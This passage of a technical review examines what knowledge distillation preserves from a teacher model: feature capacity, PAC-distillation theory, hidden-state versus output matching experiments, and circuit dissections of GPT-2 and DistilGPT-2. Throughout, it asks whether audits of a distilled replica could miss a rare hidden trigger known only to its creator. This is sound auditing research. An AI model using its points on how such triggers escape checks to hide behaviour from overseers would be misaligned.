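Ashkboos and colleagues tested how much large models depend on their low-variance directions. They rotated each model's hidden states to align the coordinates with the principal components, then deleted the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99% of their performance on standard tasks. A smaller model, Phi-2, kept 90%. These results are encouraging for compression, but scores on standard tasks would be much the same whether or not the deleted directions held a feature that responds to a rare trigger.

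A narrow network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is known as superposition. Overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, so superposition works well if each feature is active on few inputs. The limit on the projector still holds, but the student's nonlinear layers may be able to distinguish more than 640 features.

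Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimate how many features fit. If each feature is inactive on a fraction α of inputs, their formula gives a hidden state of width d room for at most d·g(α) features, where

g(α) = 1 / ( (1 − α) · ln( 1/(1 − α) ) )

They applied it to Pythia-410M, an open language model of width 1,024. They counted its features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In layer 12 they found 28,665 features, which were inactive 99.24% of the time on average. At that level of sparsity, g is about 27, so a student would need a width of about 1,065 to hold all the features. A student of width 128 would have room for 3,446 and would lose the other 25,219.

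Their theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features, as measured by average squared activation, which again ranks rare features last. The dropped features set a lower limit on the student's loss, however long it trains.

Sarkar and Deka trained five students of different widths to match the teacher's outputs, and the narrower ones did level off at higher losses. The KL divergence from the teacher was 0.586 per token at width 1,024 and 1.320 at width 128. Simple classifiers could still detect from the narrowest student's hidden states whether a text was in French, contained code or dealt with law. Across six such properties, accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average. An auditor who tests only for broad concepts can therefore miss that a narrow student lacks thousands of finer features.

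The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The formula gives the teacher's 1,024 dimensions a capacity of 27,568 features, fewer than Sarkar and Deka found in them. It also gives an infinite capacity for features that are always active, when the answer should be one feature per dimension. Sarkar and Deka themselves estimate that width explains only 56% of the loss at width 128 and almost none at width 1,024.

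Sarkar and Deka also left out any feature active less than once in 100,000 times. This matters for audits because the 28,665 features wouldn't include one for a one-in-a-million trigger.

### Distilling into models that people can read

Boix-Adserà's theory of distilling networks into readable models, such as decision trees, adapts a standard machine learning framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct").

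In PAC-distillation, an algorithm receives the teacher, including its weights, and n random inputs. It must return a student from a permitted class, such as decision trees of a certain size. The algorithm succeeds if, for every teacher in the source class and every distribution of inputs,

P( error ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the error is measured on new inputs from the same distribution. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the student must agree with the teacher on at least 99% of inputs, and the algorithm may fail to find such a student at most 5% of the time.

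Sometimes no algorithm can distil a teacher into the permitted class of students. In Boix-Adserà's simplest example, the teacher always answers 0 and the only permitted student always answers 1. A teacher with a finite number of possible inputs, such as any classifier that reads text of limited length, can be distilled to any desired accuracy only if the permitted class contains a student that computes exactly the same function. If N inputs are equally likely, a single mistake gives an error of 1/N, so a student with a smaller error must match the teacher on every input. A fixed class of readable models can therefore replicate a network perfectly only if the network's behaviour is simple enough for a model in that class to express.

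When distillation to any accuracy is possible, it takes little data. Boix-Adserà proves that ln(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough, whatever the size of the two models, if computing time doesn't matter. With δ = 0.05, that is 300 inputs for an error ε of 0.01 and about 3 million for an error of one in a million. To prove that no algorithm can use far fewer, Boix-Adserà considers students that copy the teacher on inputs 1 to i and get every later input wrong. An algorithm given only small numbers cannot determine how large i needs to be.

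If the student is too small to copy its teacher, the algorithm can only look for the best student available, and in the worst case the number of inputs it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

### How hidden states help to find a simple model

Access to the teacher makes the biggest difference to computing time. Suppose a network takes 100 yes-or-no variables as input but its answer depends on only five of them. Researchers believe that learning such a rule from noisy examples takes on the order of 100⁵, or 10 billion, operations. Someone who can query the trained network, even without access to its hidden states, can find the five variables and tabulate the rule with a few hundred queries, give or take a constant factor.

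Decision trees are harder. Finding a small tree that matches a network is NP-hard in general if the algorithm can only question the network, so probably no fast method exists. Boix-Adserà gets around this by assuming that the network's hidden states contain the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form. Each step is a condition such as "variable 7 is true and variable 12 is false". The assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that for every such condition c there is a list of weights w, of limited size, with

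w · φ(x) = 1 if c holds for input x, and 0 if it doesn't

where φ(x) collects the activations of all the network's internal neurons.

The algorithm first looks for these conditions, starting with those on a single variable. It trains a linear probe for each one to test whether it can be read from φ(x). It keeps the conditions that pass, extends each by one more variable, and tests again. The search stays manageable because activations of limited size can't encode too many conditions in this way, as Boix-Adserà proves. The algorithm then assembles the best tree from the conditions it has found.

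In a test on random trees of depth 5 over 100 variables, the algorithm checked about 540,000 conditions, while a brute-force search would have had to check about 2.5 billion. Four of the five trees it recovered matched the original on essentially every input, and the fifth matched on 97%. With about 8,000 checks, the algorithm recovered trees that were right on 69% to 81% of inputs.

This method uses hidden states differently from FitNets and TinyBERT. The algorithm uses the teacher's activations only to guide its search for a tree, which is a set of explicit rules that an auditor can read. The finished tree has no hidden states to compare with the teacher's.

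Rare behaviour is still a problem. Suppose a trigger requires 20 particular variables to be true. It appears in about one in a million uniformly random inputs, and a decision tree needs a branch 20 steps deep to detect it. The fast version of Boix-Adserà's algorithm, which works for uniformly random inputs, saves time by cutting the tree off at a depth where the missing branches hardly affect the average error. It would drop the trigger unless the permitted error was below about one in a million. The version for arbitrary distributions can keep the full depth, but its running time grows exponentially with depth. Neither version guarantees accuracy on inputs from a different distribution, and Boix-Adserà lists obtaining such a guarantee as an open problem.

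The choice of readable model also matters. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, consider whether two points in a network are at most two steps apart. A short procedure with a loop can answer this, but a decision tree can't stay small as the number of points grows. They therefore distil into graph neural networks, which repeat one local rule at every point, and write that rule as a small decision tree. Their guarantee makes a similar assumption about hidden states, and the method is efficient only for a fixed number of points, a few repetitions and a shallow rule.

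No one has a comparable result for language models. Boix-Adserà thinks decision trees and very small circuits are almost certainly inadequate, because language models memorise far more information than a tree or circuit of that kind can hold. One suggestion is a student with a large memory and a small readable circuit that looks things up in it, but no algorithm yet exists for distilling a language model into that form.

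## Training experiments: hidden states, outputs and task loss compared

A hidden-state loss guarantees little, but it might still produce a better student. In May 2026, Guigon and colleagues published a large controlled test of this on language models. They trained students from random weights using four methods, each with the same amount of compute.

### Equal compute, nearly equal students

The students had 123 million and 735 million parameters, and the teacher had 3.4 billion. All of them trained on C4, a collection of English web text. The smaller student trained on up to 108 billion tokens and the larger one on up to 168 billion.

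In the table below, joint matching keeps the hidden-state term throughout training, and two-phase matching uses it only in the short first phase. Log-perplexity is the average task loss on text the student hasn't seen. A value of 3.005 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The error rates are averages over five tests of common sense, school science and word prediction.

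| Training method | Log-perplexity, 123M | Log-perplexity, 735M | Average error, 123M | Average error, 735M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 3.063 | 2.639 | 49.6% | 39.7% |
| Output matching | 3.005 | 2.609 | 47.9% | 38.3% |
| Joint matching | 3.005 | 2.608 | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| Two-phase matching | 3.000 | 2.607 | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| (Teacher) | 2.397 | 2.397 | 32.5% | 32.5% |

Both students reached lower log-perplexity with output matching than with the task loss, and hidden-state matching added almost no further improvement. For the smaller student, switching from the task loss to output matching lowered log-perplexity by 0.058, and two-phase matching lowered it by another 0.005. For the larger student, the reductions were 0.030 and 0.002.

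No method did best on every test. With the larger student, two-phase matching made slightly fewer errors than output matching when picking the most likely ending for a short passage (42.6% against 42.8%), but slightly more on science questions (40.9% against 40.2%).

The table shows each method's best run, which slightly favors hidden-state matching because it had more runs to choose from. Guigon and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings per student for each form of hidden-state matching and 12 for output matching. They ran each combination only once, so they can't say how much a result would change with a different random start.

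The small gain from two-phase matching is probably real, because at the same settings it had lower log-perplexity than output matching in 44 of 48 comparisons, with three ties and one loss. But the gain nearly vanished when output matching worked well. For the larger student, it averaged 0.016 at the lowest learning rate and 0.001 at the highest, where output matching worked best. Guigon and colleagues suggest that phase 1 gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn.

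The result for joint matching is harder to interpret, because the hidden-state term may have been too small to affect training. It averages the squared difference between two vectors of length 1 over 2,560 coordinates, so it can't exceed 4/2,560, or about 0.0016. The largest weight Guigon and colleagues gave it was 0.1. If the code follows the published formula, the term never added more than 0.00016 to the loss, while the task loss added more than a thousand times as much. That would explain why the joint students scored almost exactly the same as the output-matched ones. The paper doesn't report how close any student's hidden states came to the teacher's.

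### Why earlier studies found larger gains

Many earlier papers reported clear benefits from hidden-state matching, and Guigon and colleagues offer four explanations for the difference.

One possible explanation is that most earlier comparisons gave each method the same number of tokens instead of the same compute, and some forms of hidden-state matching use more compute per token. This can't explain much when the method is simple, since joint matching in their own set-up used only 2.7% more compute per token than output matching.

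A second explanation is that researchers who propose a new method tend to tune it more carefully than the baseline. The learning rate alone could produce a large false gain. Raising it from the lowest to the highest value improved the smaller student's log-perplexity under output matching from 3.481 to 3.005, about 95 times the gain from two-phase matching.

The third is that earlier students were mostly trained for a different purpose. They were usually models that read or translate text, and they learned a particular task from a teacher whose hidden states already suited that task. Extra guidance is more useful to a student trained on a small dataset than to one trained on 108 billion tokens, which gets a great deal of information from the teacher's outputs. This may be why Yu and colleagues saw large gains in students that started from random weights.

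Finally, a recipe designed for image networks with a few million parameters may need more than small changes to work on language models. Guigon and colleagues matched only one layer, with one teacher and two students, so another design could still get better results.

### Students trained on hidden states alone

Every student in that study learned from the teacher's outputs or from the actual next tokens for at least 95% of its training. Han trained a student without either, starting from a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, with random weights in all 24 layers. Han kept the teacher's token table, which turns tokens into vectors and, in this model, also turns the last hidden state into token scores.

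| Loss | CKA with teacher | Perplexity relative to teacher | Same top prediction as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 times | about 0% |
| Output matching only | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

The student with almost perfect CKA couldn't predict text at all, and the student that predicted text best had the lowest CKA. This mismatch is consistent with the rotation argument.

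However, Han's CKA loss compared hidden states only at the last token of each text, while output matching covered every token. When Han restricted output matching to the last token, it also failed, and perplexity stayed more than 700 times the teacher's. Some of the contrast in the table may therefore come from this difference in token coverage.

Han also tested a student that was already a working language model. The teacher was Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a width of 1,536, and the student was the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a width of 896. A learned linear projector mapped between the two widths. Before distillation, the student had a perplexity of 21.15 on Wikipedia text. After 2,000 steps, its perplexity was 20.77 with output matching alone and 20.94 with hidden-state matching added. Hidden-state matching alone raised the perplexity above one million in all three runs.

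A poorly trained projector could have caused this collapse, so Han built a test with tiny transformers and calculated the best possible projector at every step. The student trained on hidden states alone still matched the teacher's top prediction only 3% of the time, compared with 21% for the student trained on outputs.

Han left the task loss out of the Qwen runs because adding it to output matching made perplexity about ten times worse, even at lower learning rates. Guigon and colleagues included the task loss in all their output-matching runs and saw no similar effect. Something unusual in Han's set-up may therefore have made the training fragile, which is a reason for caution about the Qwen runs.

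In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (October 2026), Khanbayov and Kurban reported that the collapse seen with Han's code also occurred in five pairs of pretrained models. They trained the student either to reproduce the teacher's last hidden states, using squared error, or to match the probabilities produced by passing those states through the teacher's output layer. The table gives perplexity on unseen text after 500 steps, or about a million tokens. The last column shows the perplexity of a model that gives every token the same probability, which equals the vocabulary size.

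| Teacher and student | Matching hidden states | Matching rebuilt outputs | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 0.6B | 83,248 | 18.6 | 151,936 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 1.7B | 117,018 | 13.9 | 151,936 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 244,352 | 14.3 | 262,144 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B to 1B | 55,517 | 11.7 | 128,256 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B to 360M | 685 | 12.6 | 49,152 |

Four of the five students ended up not much better than uniform guessing, although they had started as working language models. Their training loss looked healthy throughout, falling from 14.2 to 0.75 for the first pair.

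The teacher's hidden states must have contained the necessary information, since the second method trained a good student on them. The two methods differed in whether the loss accounted for how a hidden state becomes a prediction.

### How much of the collapse comes from the reader?

A hidden-state loss changes the student's hidden states but does not train its reader to use them. If that is the only problem, these collapses are weak evidence about the quality of the matched states, and training the reader afterwards should repair the student.

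A useful comparison is a student whose output layer already fits the teacher's hidden states. Kovalev and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models*, created such a student by removing the two least important of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B. It kept the teacher's width and output layer, so it needed no projector, and bringing its last hidden states closer to the teacher's also made them better suited to that output layer. They measured quality as the average score on seven tests of knowledge, translation, summarising and copying.

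| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.636 |
| Two layers removed, no retraining | 0.608 |
| Hidden-state matching alone | 0.623 to 0.625 |
| Output matching alone, four versions | 0.608 to 0.624 |
| Best combination of both | 0.626 |

Hidden-state matching alone recovered more than half of the lost quality, about as much as the best version of output matching, so it doesn't destroy a language model when the part that reads the hidden states fits them. The test was easy, though, because the student had lost only two layers and still worked well before retraining.

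Guigon and colleagues trained students in two phases, and their results support the same conclusion. At the end of phase 1, a student's upper half still has its random starting weights, so the student's predictions must be useless. Phase 2 then trains the upper half, and the finished student predicts slightly better than one that skipped phase 1. But phase 2 also changes the lower half, so this improvement doesn't show that the matched states were usable without further changes.

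Han tests one part of the reader more directly, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose output layer has its own weights, separate from the input table. Han damaged some of the model's middle layers and repaired them with CKA and output matching together. Perplexity ended at 2.3 times the teacher's when the output layer was frozen and 1.2 times when it was trained. Training the output layer helped, but both runs used output matching, so the comparison doesn't show what this training would do after hidden-state matching alone.

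Matching the hidden states, freezing the matched layers and then training only the reader would settle the matter, but none of these studies did this. A check that takes less compute would be to pass the student's projected states through the teacher's reader, which in Khanbayov and Kurban's set-up is the teacher's output layer. Good predictions would show that the student had learned the teacher's states and that the problem lay only in its own output layer.

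Han came close to such a test. One set of students had the teacher's width and token table, and was trained to match its hidden states by squared error without a projector. A student of this kind that matched the last hidden state exactly would give the same outputs as the teacher. Han reports CKA for these students (0.967 on familiar text when all the middle layers started from random weights) but not perplexity.

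The untrained reader is the most likely explanation for most of the collapse. These experiments can't establish Han's stronger conclusion, that a teacher's abilities transfer through its outputs and not its hidden states. They do show that a low hidden-state loss or a high CKA is no evidence that a replica works, so an auditor has to check the replica's outputs too.

### Where hidden-state terms help

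Hidden-state matching has a clearer purpose when developers build the student by removing parts of the teacher. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's method for doing this, Minitron. NVIDIA shrank a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters by deleting its least important components, then retraining what was left.

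The first experiment compared the task loss with output matching, using the same compute for both. Output matching uses some of that compute to run the teacher, so the 4-billion-parameter student trained on 150 billion tokens with the task loss and 100 billion with output matching. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the student scored 24.6% with the task loss and 37.8% with output matching. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, it scored 50.9% and 51.0%, respectively. Output matching alone also worked better than a mixture of the two losses.

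Muralidharan and colleagues then added loss terms for matching the teacher's hidden states and embeddings. These terms did not improve students that kept all or nearly all of the teacher's layers, including both final Minitron models, which kept all 32. For students that lose many layers, they recommend combining the extra terms with output matching.

This advice makes sense because, when layers are removed, the layer after the gap receives hidden states that it never received in training, and a hidden-state loss can correct them at that point. Removing layers also does more damage than making them narrower. After a short retraining, a student with half of the teacher's layers had a task loss of 2.155, while a narrower student with fewer parameters had 2.049.

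Developers have mostly not followed the advice, however. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), the follow-up to Minitron, cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16 and retrained it with output matching alone. Two papers from 2026 did the same and cited the original Minitron results as the reason. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* compresses a Polish language model, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, by Ghita, Desai and Boier, compresses a 32-billion-parameter model to classify financial news. These choices suggest that output matching is simpler to run and good enough in practice, but they are not new tests of hidden-state matching.

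The case for matching hidden states is stronger when a transformer is converted to another design. MOHAWK, a method from 2024, replaces a transformer's attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. It first trains each new layer to mix tokens the way the teacher's attention does, then trains each new block to reproduce the corresponding teacher block's output on the same input, and finally trains the whole student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Hidden states are useful here because the new layers start without the teacher's abilities and have to work with weights copied from the teacher, which were trained on the teacher's hidden states.

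If the original model already contains state-space layers, pruning keeps their trained weights, which largely removes the need to match hidden states. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) prunes models that combine attention with state-space layers, then retrains them by matching outputs alone.

In all these cases, hidden-state matching repairs or replaces part of a network whose remaining parts come from the teacher. A replica made this way is more likely to work like its teacher than one trained from random weights, because many of its weights are the teacher's own. But it also saves an auditor less work, because it is closer to the teacher in size. Minitron's students are about half and a quarter of their teacher's size, while the smaller student in Guigon and colleagues' work is one twenty-seventh of its teacher's size.

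### Recovery stops where the training text stops

The results so far come mostly from text similar to the training text, but Han also tested students on a different kind of text. Han randomized the weights in 40% of the middle layers of two larger models, then retrained them with CKA and output matching together. Han retrained some students on only one domain of text, and others on that domain and a second one. The table shows perplexity relative to the teacher and, in brackets, how often student and teacher gave the same top prediction.

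| Model | Retraining text | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | First domain only | 1.2 times (94%) | 211 times (7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both domains | 1.3 times (94%) | 1.4 times (82%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First domain only | 1.00 times (80%) | 159 times (12%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both domains | 0.98 times (87%) | 1.10 times (92%) |

The Qwen student trained on only one domain looked like a good replica of its teacher on that domain but had almost nothing in common with it on the other. This happened even though most of the student's weights were still the teacher's and its loss included a hidden-state term.

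The similarity of hidden states was also high only on the kinds of text used in training. In the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B model, with the same share of damaged layers, training on CKA alone brought CKA to 0.998 on the first domain but only 0.53 on the second. Adding text from the second domain to the training data raised CKA there to 0.996. A developer who measures CKA only on familiar text can therefore greatly overestimate it on unfamiliar text.

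The gap would probably be smaller for most distilled models, because developers usually train students on a broad mixture of text, whereas Han's random layers had to learn everything from the retraining text. But even a broad mixture would lack a trigger known only to the person who created that trigger.

Han's experiment doesn't compare hidden-state matching with output matching on the second domain, because the larger students all used both. It shows that adding a hidden-state term doesn't always make a student's resemblance to its teacher carry over to new text, though the term may still help a little.

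### What average prediction leaves out

A student can match its teacher's perplexity without making the same predictions. After retraining on the first domain alone, Han's Llama student had exactly the teacher's perplexity on that domain, but its top prediction differed from the teacher's on one token in five. Guigon and colleagues don't report their students' agreement with the teacher. Their two-phase students predict text slightly better than their output-matched students, but it isn't known whether they repeat more of the teacher's mistakes.

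High agreement on single tokens doesn't guarantee similar behaviour over a whole answer either. In another of Han's experiments, a damaged 0.5-billion-parameter student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher until the two gave the same top prediction about 98% of the time when the student was always given the correct preceding text. When the student wrote freely, it drifted from what the teacher would have written, and sometimes repeated itself or invented details. If disagreements were independent, a student with 98% agreement would have a 13% chance of matching its teacher for 100 tokens in a row. Adding a projector and a hidden-state term didn't reduce the drift.

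Rare behaviour also barely affects average log-perplexity. If a student lacked a response that affects one token in a million, and its log-perplexity were 10 higher on each of those tokens, its average would rise by only 0.00001. The gain of 0.005 from two-phase matching is 500 times larger, so a developer who chose by perplexity would prefer a student with that gain even if it had lost the behaviour.

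## Dissections of finished students: which mechanisms survive

Perplexity can't show whether a student computes its answers the way its teacher does. Researchers can check this directly if they already know which circuit the teacher uses for a task, by looking for the same circuit in the student. Much of this work compares GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with DistilGPT-2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12.

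### How activation patching works

A transformer layer divides its attention among several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. A block called an MLP follows the heads and processes each token separately. A circuit consists of some of these heads and MLPs. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero and write the layer first, so head 9.1 is head 1 of layer 9.

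Given the text "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to", GPT-2 usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object, using a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and late heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

Activation patching tests whether a component contributes to such an answer. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves the component's output. Next comes a corrupted sentence that lacks the clue, for example one with three different names. The researcher runs the model on it twice, once as it is and once with the saved output in place of the component's own. The score is the share of the original behaviour that comes back:

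score = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3 on the original sentence, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as likely as "John". If the difference is 0 on the corrupted sentence and 1.5 after patching, the component's score is 0.5.

In ablation, the opposite test, the researcher removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with an average, and measures how much worse the model performs.

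### One circuit fails and another survives

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for two of GPT-2's circuits in DistilGPT-2. One identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The other, the greater-than circuit, handles prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They used 1,000 prompts for each task.

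| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object: mean logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than: probability on valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On the first task the student scores below the 50% expected from picking one of the two names at random. It tends to choose the repeated name. Perhaps it favours names it has seen more often, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test this. They found nothing in the student that does what the name movers do. The largest contribution of any layer to the logit difference is 2.74 in GPT-2 and 0.017 in DistilGPT-2. The attention patterns of some student heads correlated at up to 0.78 with those of a teacher's name mover, but none of these heads favoured the correct name.

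Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence of a similar function, and the greater-than result is based partly on such patterns. In GPT-2, head 9.1 attends to the last two digits of the starting year. In DistilGPT-2, the largest contributions to the answer come from layer 4 instead of layer 9, and head 4.1's attention pattern has a correlation of 0.945 with that of the teacher's head 9.1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't patch head 4.1, so they haven't shown that the student depends on it for this task. They did patch two early heads that encode the year, which restored 52% and 47% of the behaviour in the student, compared with 61% and 56% in the teacher.

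A CKA measurement would have given an auditor little warning that one of the circuits had failed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared layers at proportional depths, such as the student's layer 4 with the teacher's layer 9, and found a mean CKA of 0.921. That average hides a decline from 0.9998 in the earliest layers to 0.79 in the latest, where the name movers are, and it was measured on children's stories rather than the test prompts. A finer comparison, using a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, showed less similarity. In the middle and late layers, a typical feature's activity in the student correlated at only about 0.53 with its activity in the teacher.

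### Fewer components, each doing more

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, traced a different circuit in the same two models. The task was to continue a count interspersed with other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Both models can do it, with a logit difference of 6.1 in the teacher and 3.8 in the student. In each model, the circuit alone kept about 80% of that difference, and removing the circuit eliminated it.

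Haskins and Adams matched heads by function, using patching and probes as well as attention patterns. The table shows how much of the logit difference disappeared when they ablated each head.

| Job | Teacher's head | Student's head | Loss in teacher | Loss in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting numerals | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the last token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% | 73% |
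| Finding the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% | 78% |

The student relies far more on each head because it has fewer to fall back on. It also seems to have merged the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10 into one. It has no counterpart to the teacher's head that tracks earlier members of the sequence, or to an MLP that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number. Losing the MLP was probably an improvement.

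The same pattern appeared in two other pairs. Ablating a single component reduced the logit difference by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. The figures were 6.3% and 16.9% for BERT and DistilBERT, and 0.8% and 2.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and the 16-layer student that NVIDIA cut from it. Each student has half its teacher's layers, so the average reduction would double even if the computation were spread just as evenly, but it rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.

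A smaller circuit with no backups is easier for an auditor to find, and one ablation may be enough to expose it. But the student's ablation result exaggerates how much the teacher depends on the corresponding part. For example, removing one head might disable a harmful behaviour in the student but reduce it by only a third in the teacher.

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely two models' internals align on a task. They pair each teacher component with the most similar student component and compute

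A = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

where S is the similarity of the pair's activations and I is each component's influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each model has a value of 1. They recommend the score for choosing between students that perform equally well.

The score would be a poor way to detect a missing mechanism. Haskins and Adams found that DistilGPT-2 fails at identifying indirect objects, with a logit difference of −0.29 against the teacher's 3.26, yet it scores 0.918 on that task. The score is an average over all 156 of GPT-2's heads and MLPs, most of which have little influence in either model and so agree by default. If the student had no working counterpart for the most influential component, the mismatch in influence would lower the score by at most 1/156, or about 0.006. For comparison, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and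 student, score 0.765 on counting.

### Did distillation move the circuit, or was it copied?

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation remapped the greater-than circuit into the student's shallower stack. A simpler explanation is that Hugging Face, which developed DistilGPT-2, started it with layers copied from GPT-2. For the sibling model DistilBERT, Hugging Face copied layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, according to *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021). If it chose the same layers for DistilGPT-2, the student's layer 4 began as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9, and head 4.1 was in place before distillation started.

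The head numbers in the table above fit this explanation. Teacher layers 4, 7 and 9 correspond to student layers 2, 3 and 4, and the head number is the same in every row. Haskins and Adams found a fourth such pair, heads 4.11 and 2.11, which attend to the previous token. Four matching head numbers would occur by chance about once in 20,000 times. The sequence-tracking head that the student lacks is in the teacher's layer 1, which isn't among the six. However, the student's head 1.5 encodes the year much as the teacher's head 1.5 does, which doesn't fit the explanation because the student's layer 1 should have come from the teacher's layer 2.

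Copying would also explain some of the high CKA, because the proportional pairing that Faumi and Sumanathilaka list matches the student's layers with those same six teacher layers.

It also changes the explanation for the lost circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the indirect-object circuit failed because 19 of its 26 heads are in layers 6 to 11, which a six-layer student doesn't have. But 15 of the 26, including three of the five name movers, are in the six layers that Hugging Face probably copied. The student would then have started with more than half of the circuit, and the remaining parts failed to work together. Haskins and Adams did find weak versions of a name mover and of another head type from the circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for seven of the early heads at the teacher's layer numbers, but after copying, five of those seven positions would hold different heads.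 Their patching results are therefore weak evidence about which parts remain, but both studies found that the student can't do the task.

Whether this is evidence about hidden-state matching depends on how Hugging Face trained the student. Both dissections describe the training as output matching plus the task loss, but it probably also included a cosine term on hidden states. According to *Distil*, Hugging Face's guide to the training code, the company applied DistilBERT's method to GPT-2, and that method includes the cosine term at a fifth of the weight of output matching. *DistilGPT2*, the model's official description, calls the procedure similar to DistilBERT's. Neither description lists the weights for DistilGPT-2, but the developer of a sibling model posted its exact settings in *Reproducing DistilRoBERTa*, and they include the cosine term at the same weight.

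If the student was trained partly to match hidden states, it still lost the indirect-object circuit. That would weaken Faumi and Sumanathilaka's suggestion that matching intermediate layers might save such circuits, although a single lightly weighted term is a weak test of it. If the student wasn't trained that way, their study is about output matching alone.

The dissections also do not show that distillation caused the loss. Showing that would require training the same six copied layers on ordinary text without a teacher and testing the same circuits. Li and colleagues trained suitable models, six-layer versions of GPT-2 built from copied layers and trained with the task loss alone, but did not test their circuits. One that used half of the training text reached a perplexity of 45.19 on Wikipedia articles, against 45.26 for DistilGPT-2. After further training on such articles, DistilGPT-2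 was ahead, at 21.13 to 22.61. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not include an undistilled model in their comparison. If a control of this kind also failed on indirect objects, the missing layers would explain the loss. If it kept the greater-than circuit, that circuit's survival could not be attributed to distillation.

### Features of distilled reasoning models

Circuits are laborious to trace, so some researchers compare features instead. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, studied three Qwen models, of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason at length from text written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each of its 32,768 features has one direction in each model. If the lengths of the two directions are a and b, the second model's share of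 the feature is

b / (a + b)

A share of 0.5 means that both models have the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that only the second has it.

Most features scored close to 0.5. The features almost unique to the distilled models included some for doubting a step, which were often active around the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. Removing such features sharply lowered the distilled model's score for "Wait" but hardly changed the original model's. Strengthening a single feature made a distilled model reason at great length about 5 − 1.

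These comparisons are between each student and the same model before distillation. They show what distillation added, but not whether DeepSeek-R1 has the same features or uses them in the same way, which is what an auditor would need to know. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) has the same limitation because it applies a crosscoder to a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its base model, but not to the teacher.

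### What image students respond to

Researchers can ask which part of a picture an image classifier's decision depends on. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap of the regions that raised the score of the chosen class, and Guided Grad-CAM sharpens it to individual pixels. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) measured what share of the heat falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. They distilled a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one by matching outputs, with five combinations of temperature and loss weight.

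The fine-grained share was lower than the undistilled student's in all five settings, at 0.161 to 0.186 against 0.203. The student did worst when output matching had 90% of the weight. A related measure, whether the hottest pixels lie on the object, rose in two of the five.

The drop is not reliable, because the same undistilled network scored 0.228 instead of 0.203 in another experiment in the same paper, a gap larger than the drop at the best setting. More importantly for a replica, the score compares the student with human outlines, not with its teacher. The second experiment, which paired several kinds of teacher and student, lets us compare all three. Two of the pairs are shown here.

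| Network | Coarse share | Fine-grained share |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, undistilled | 0.063 | 0.228 |
| The same, distilled | 0.083 | 0.185 |
| Its teacher, a large convolutional network | 0.089 | 0.339 |
| Small transformer, undistilled | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| The same, distilled | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Its teacher, a large transformer | 0.100 | 0.032 |

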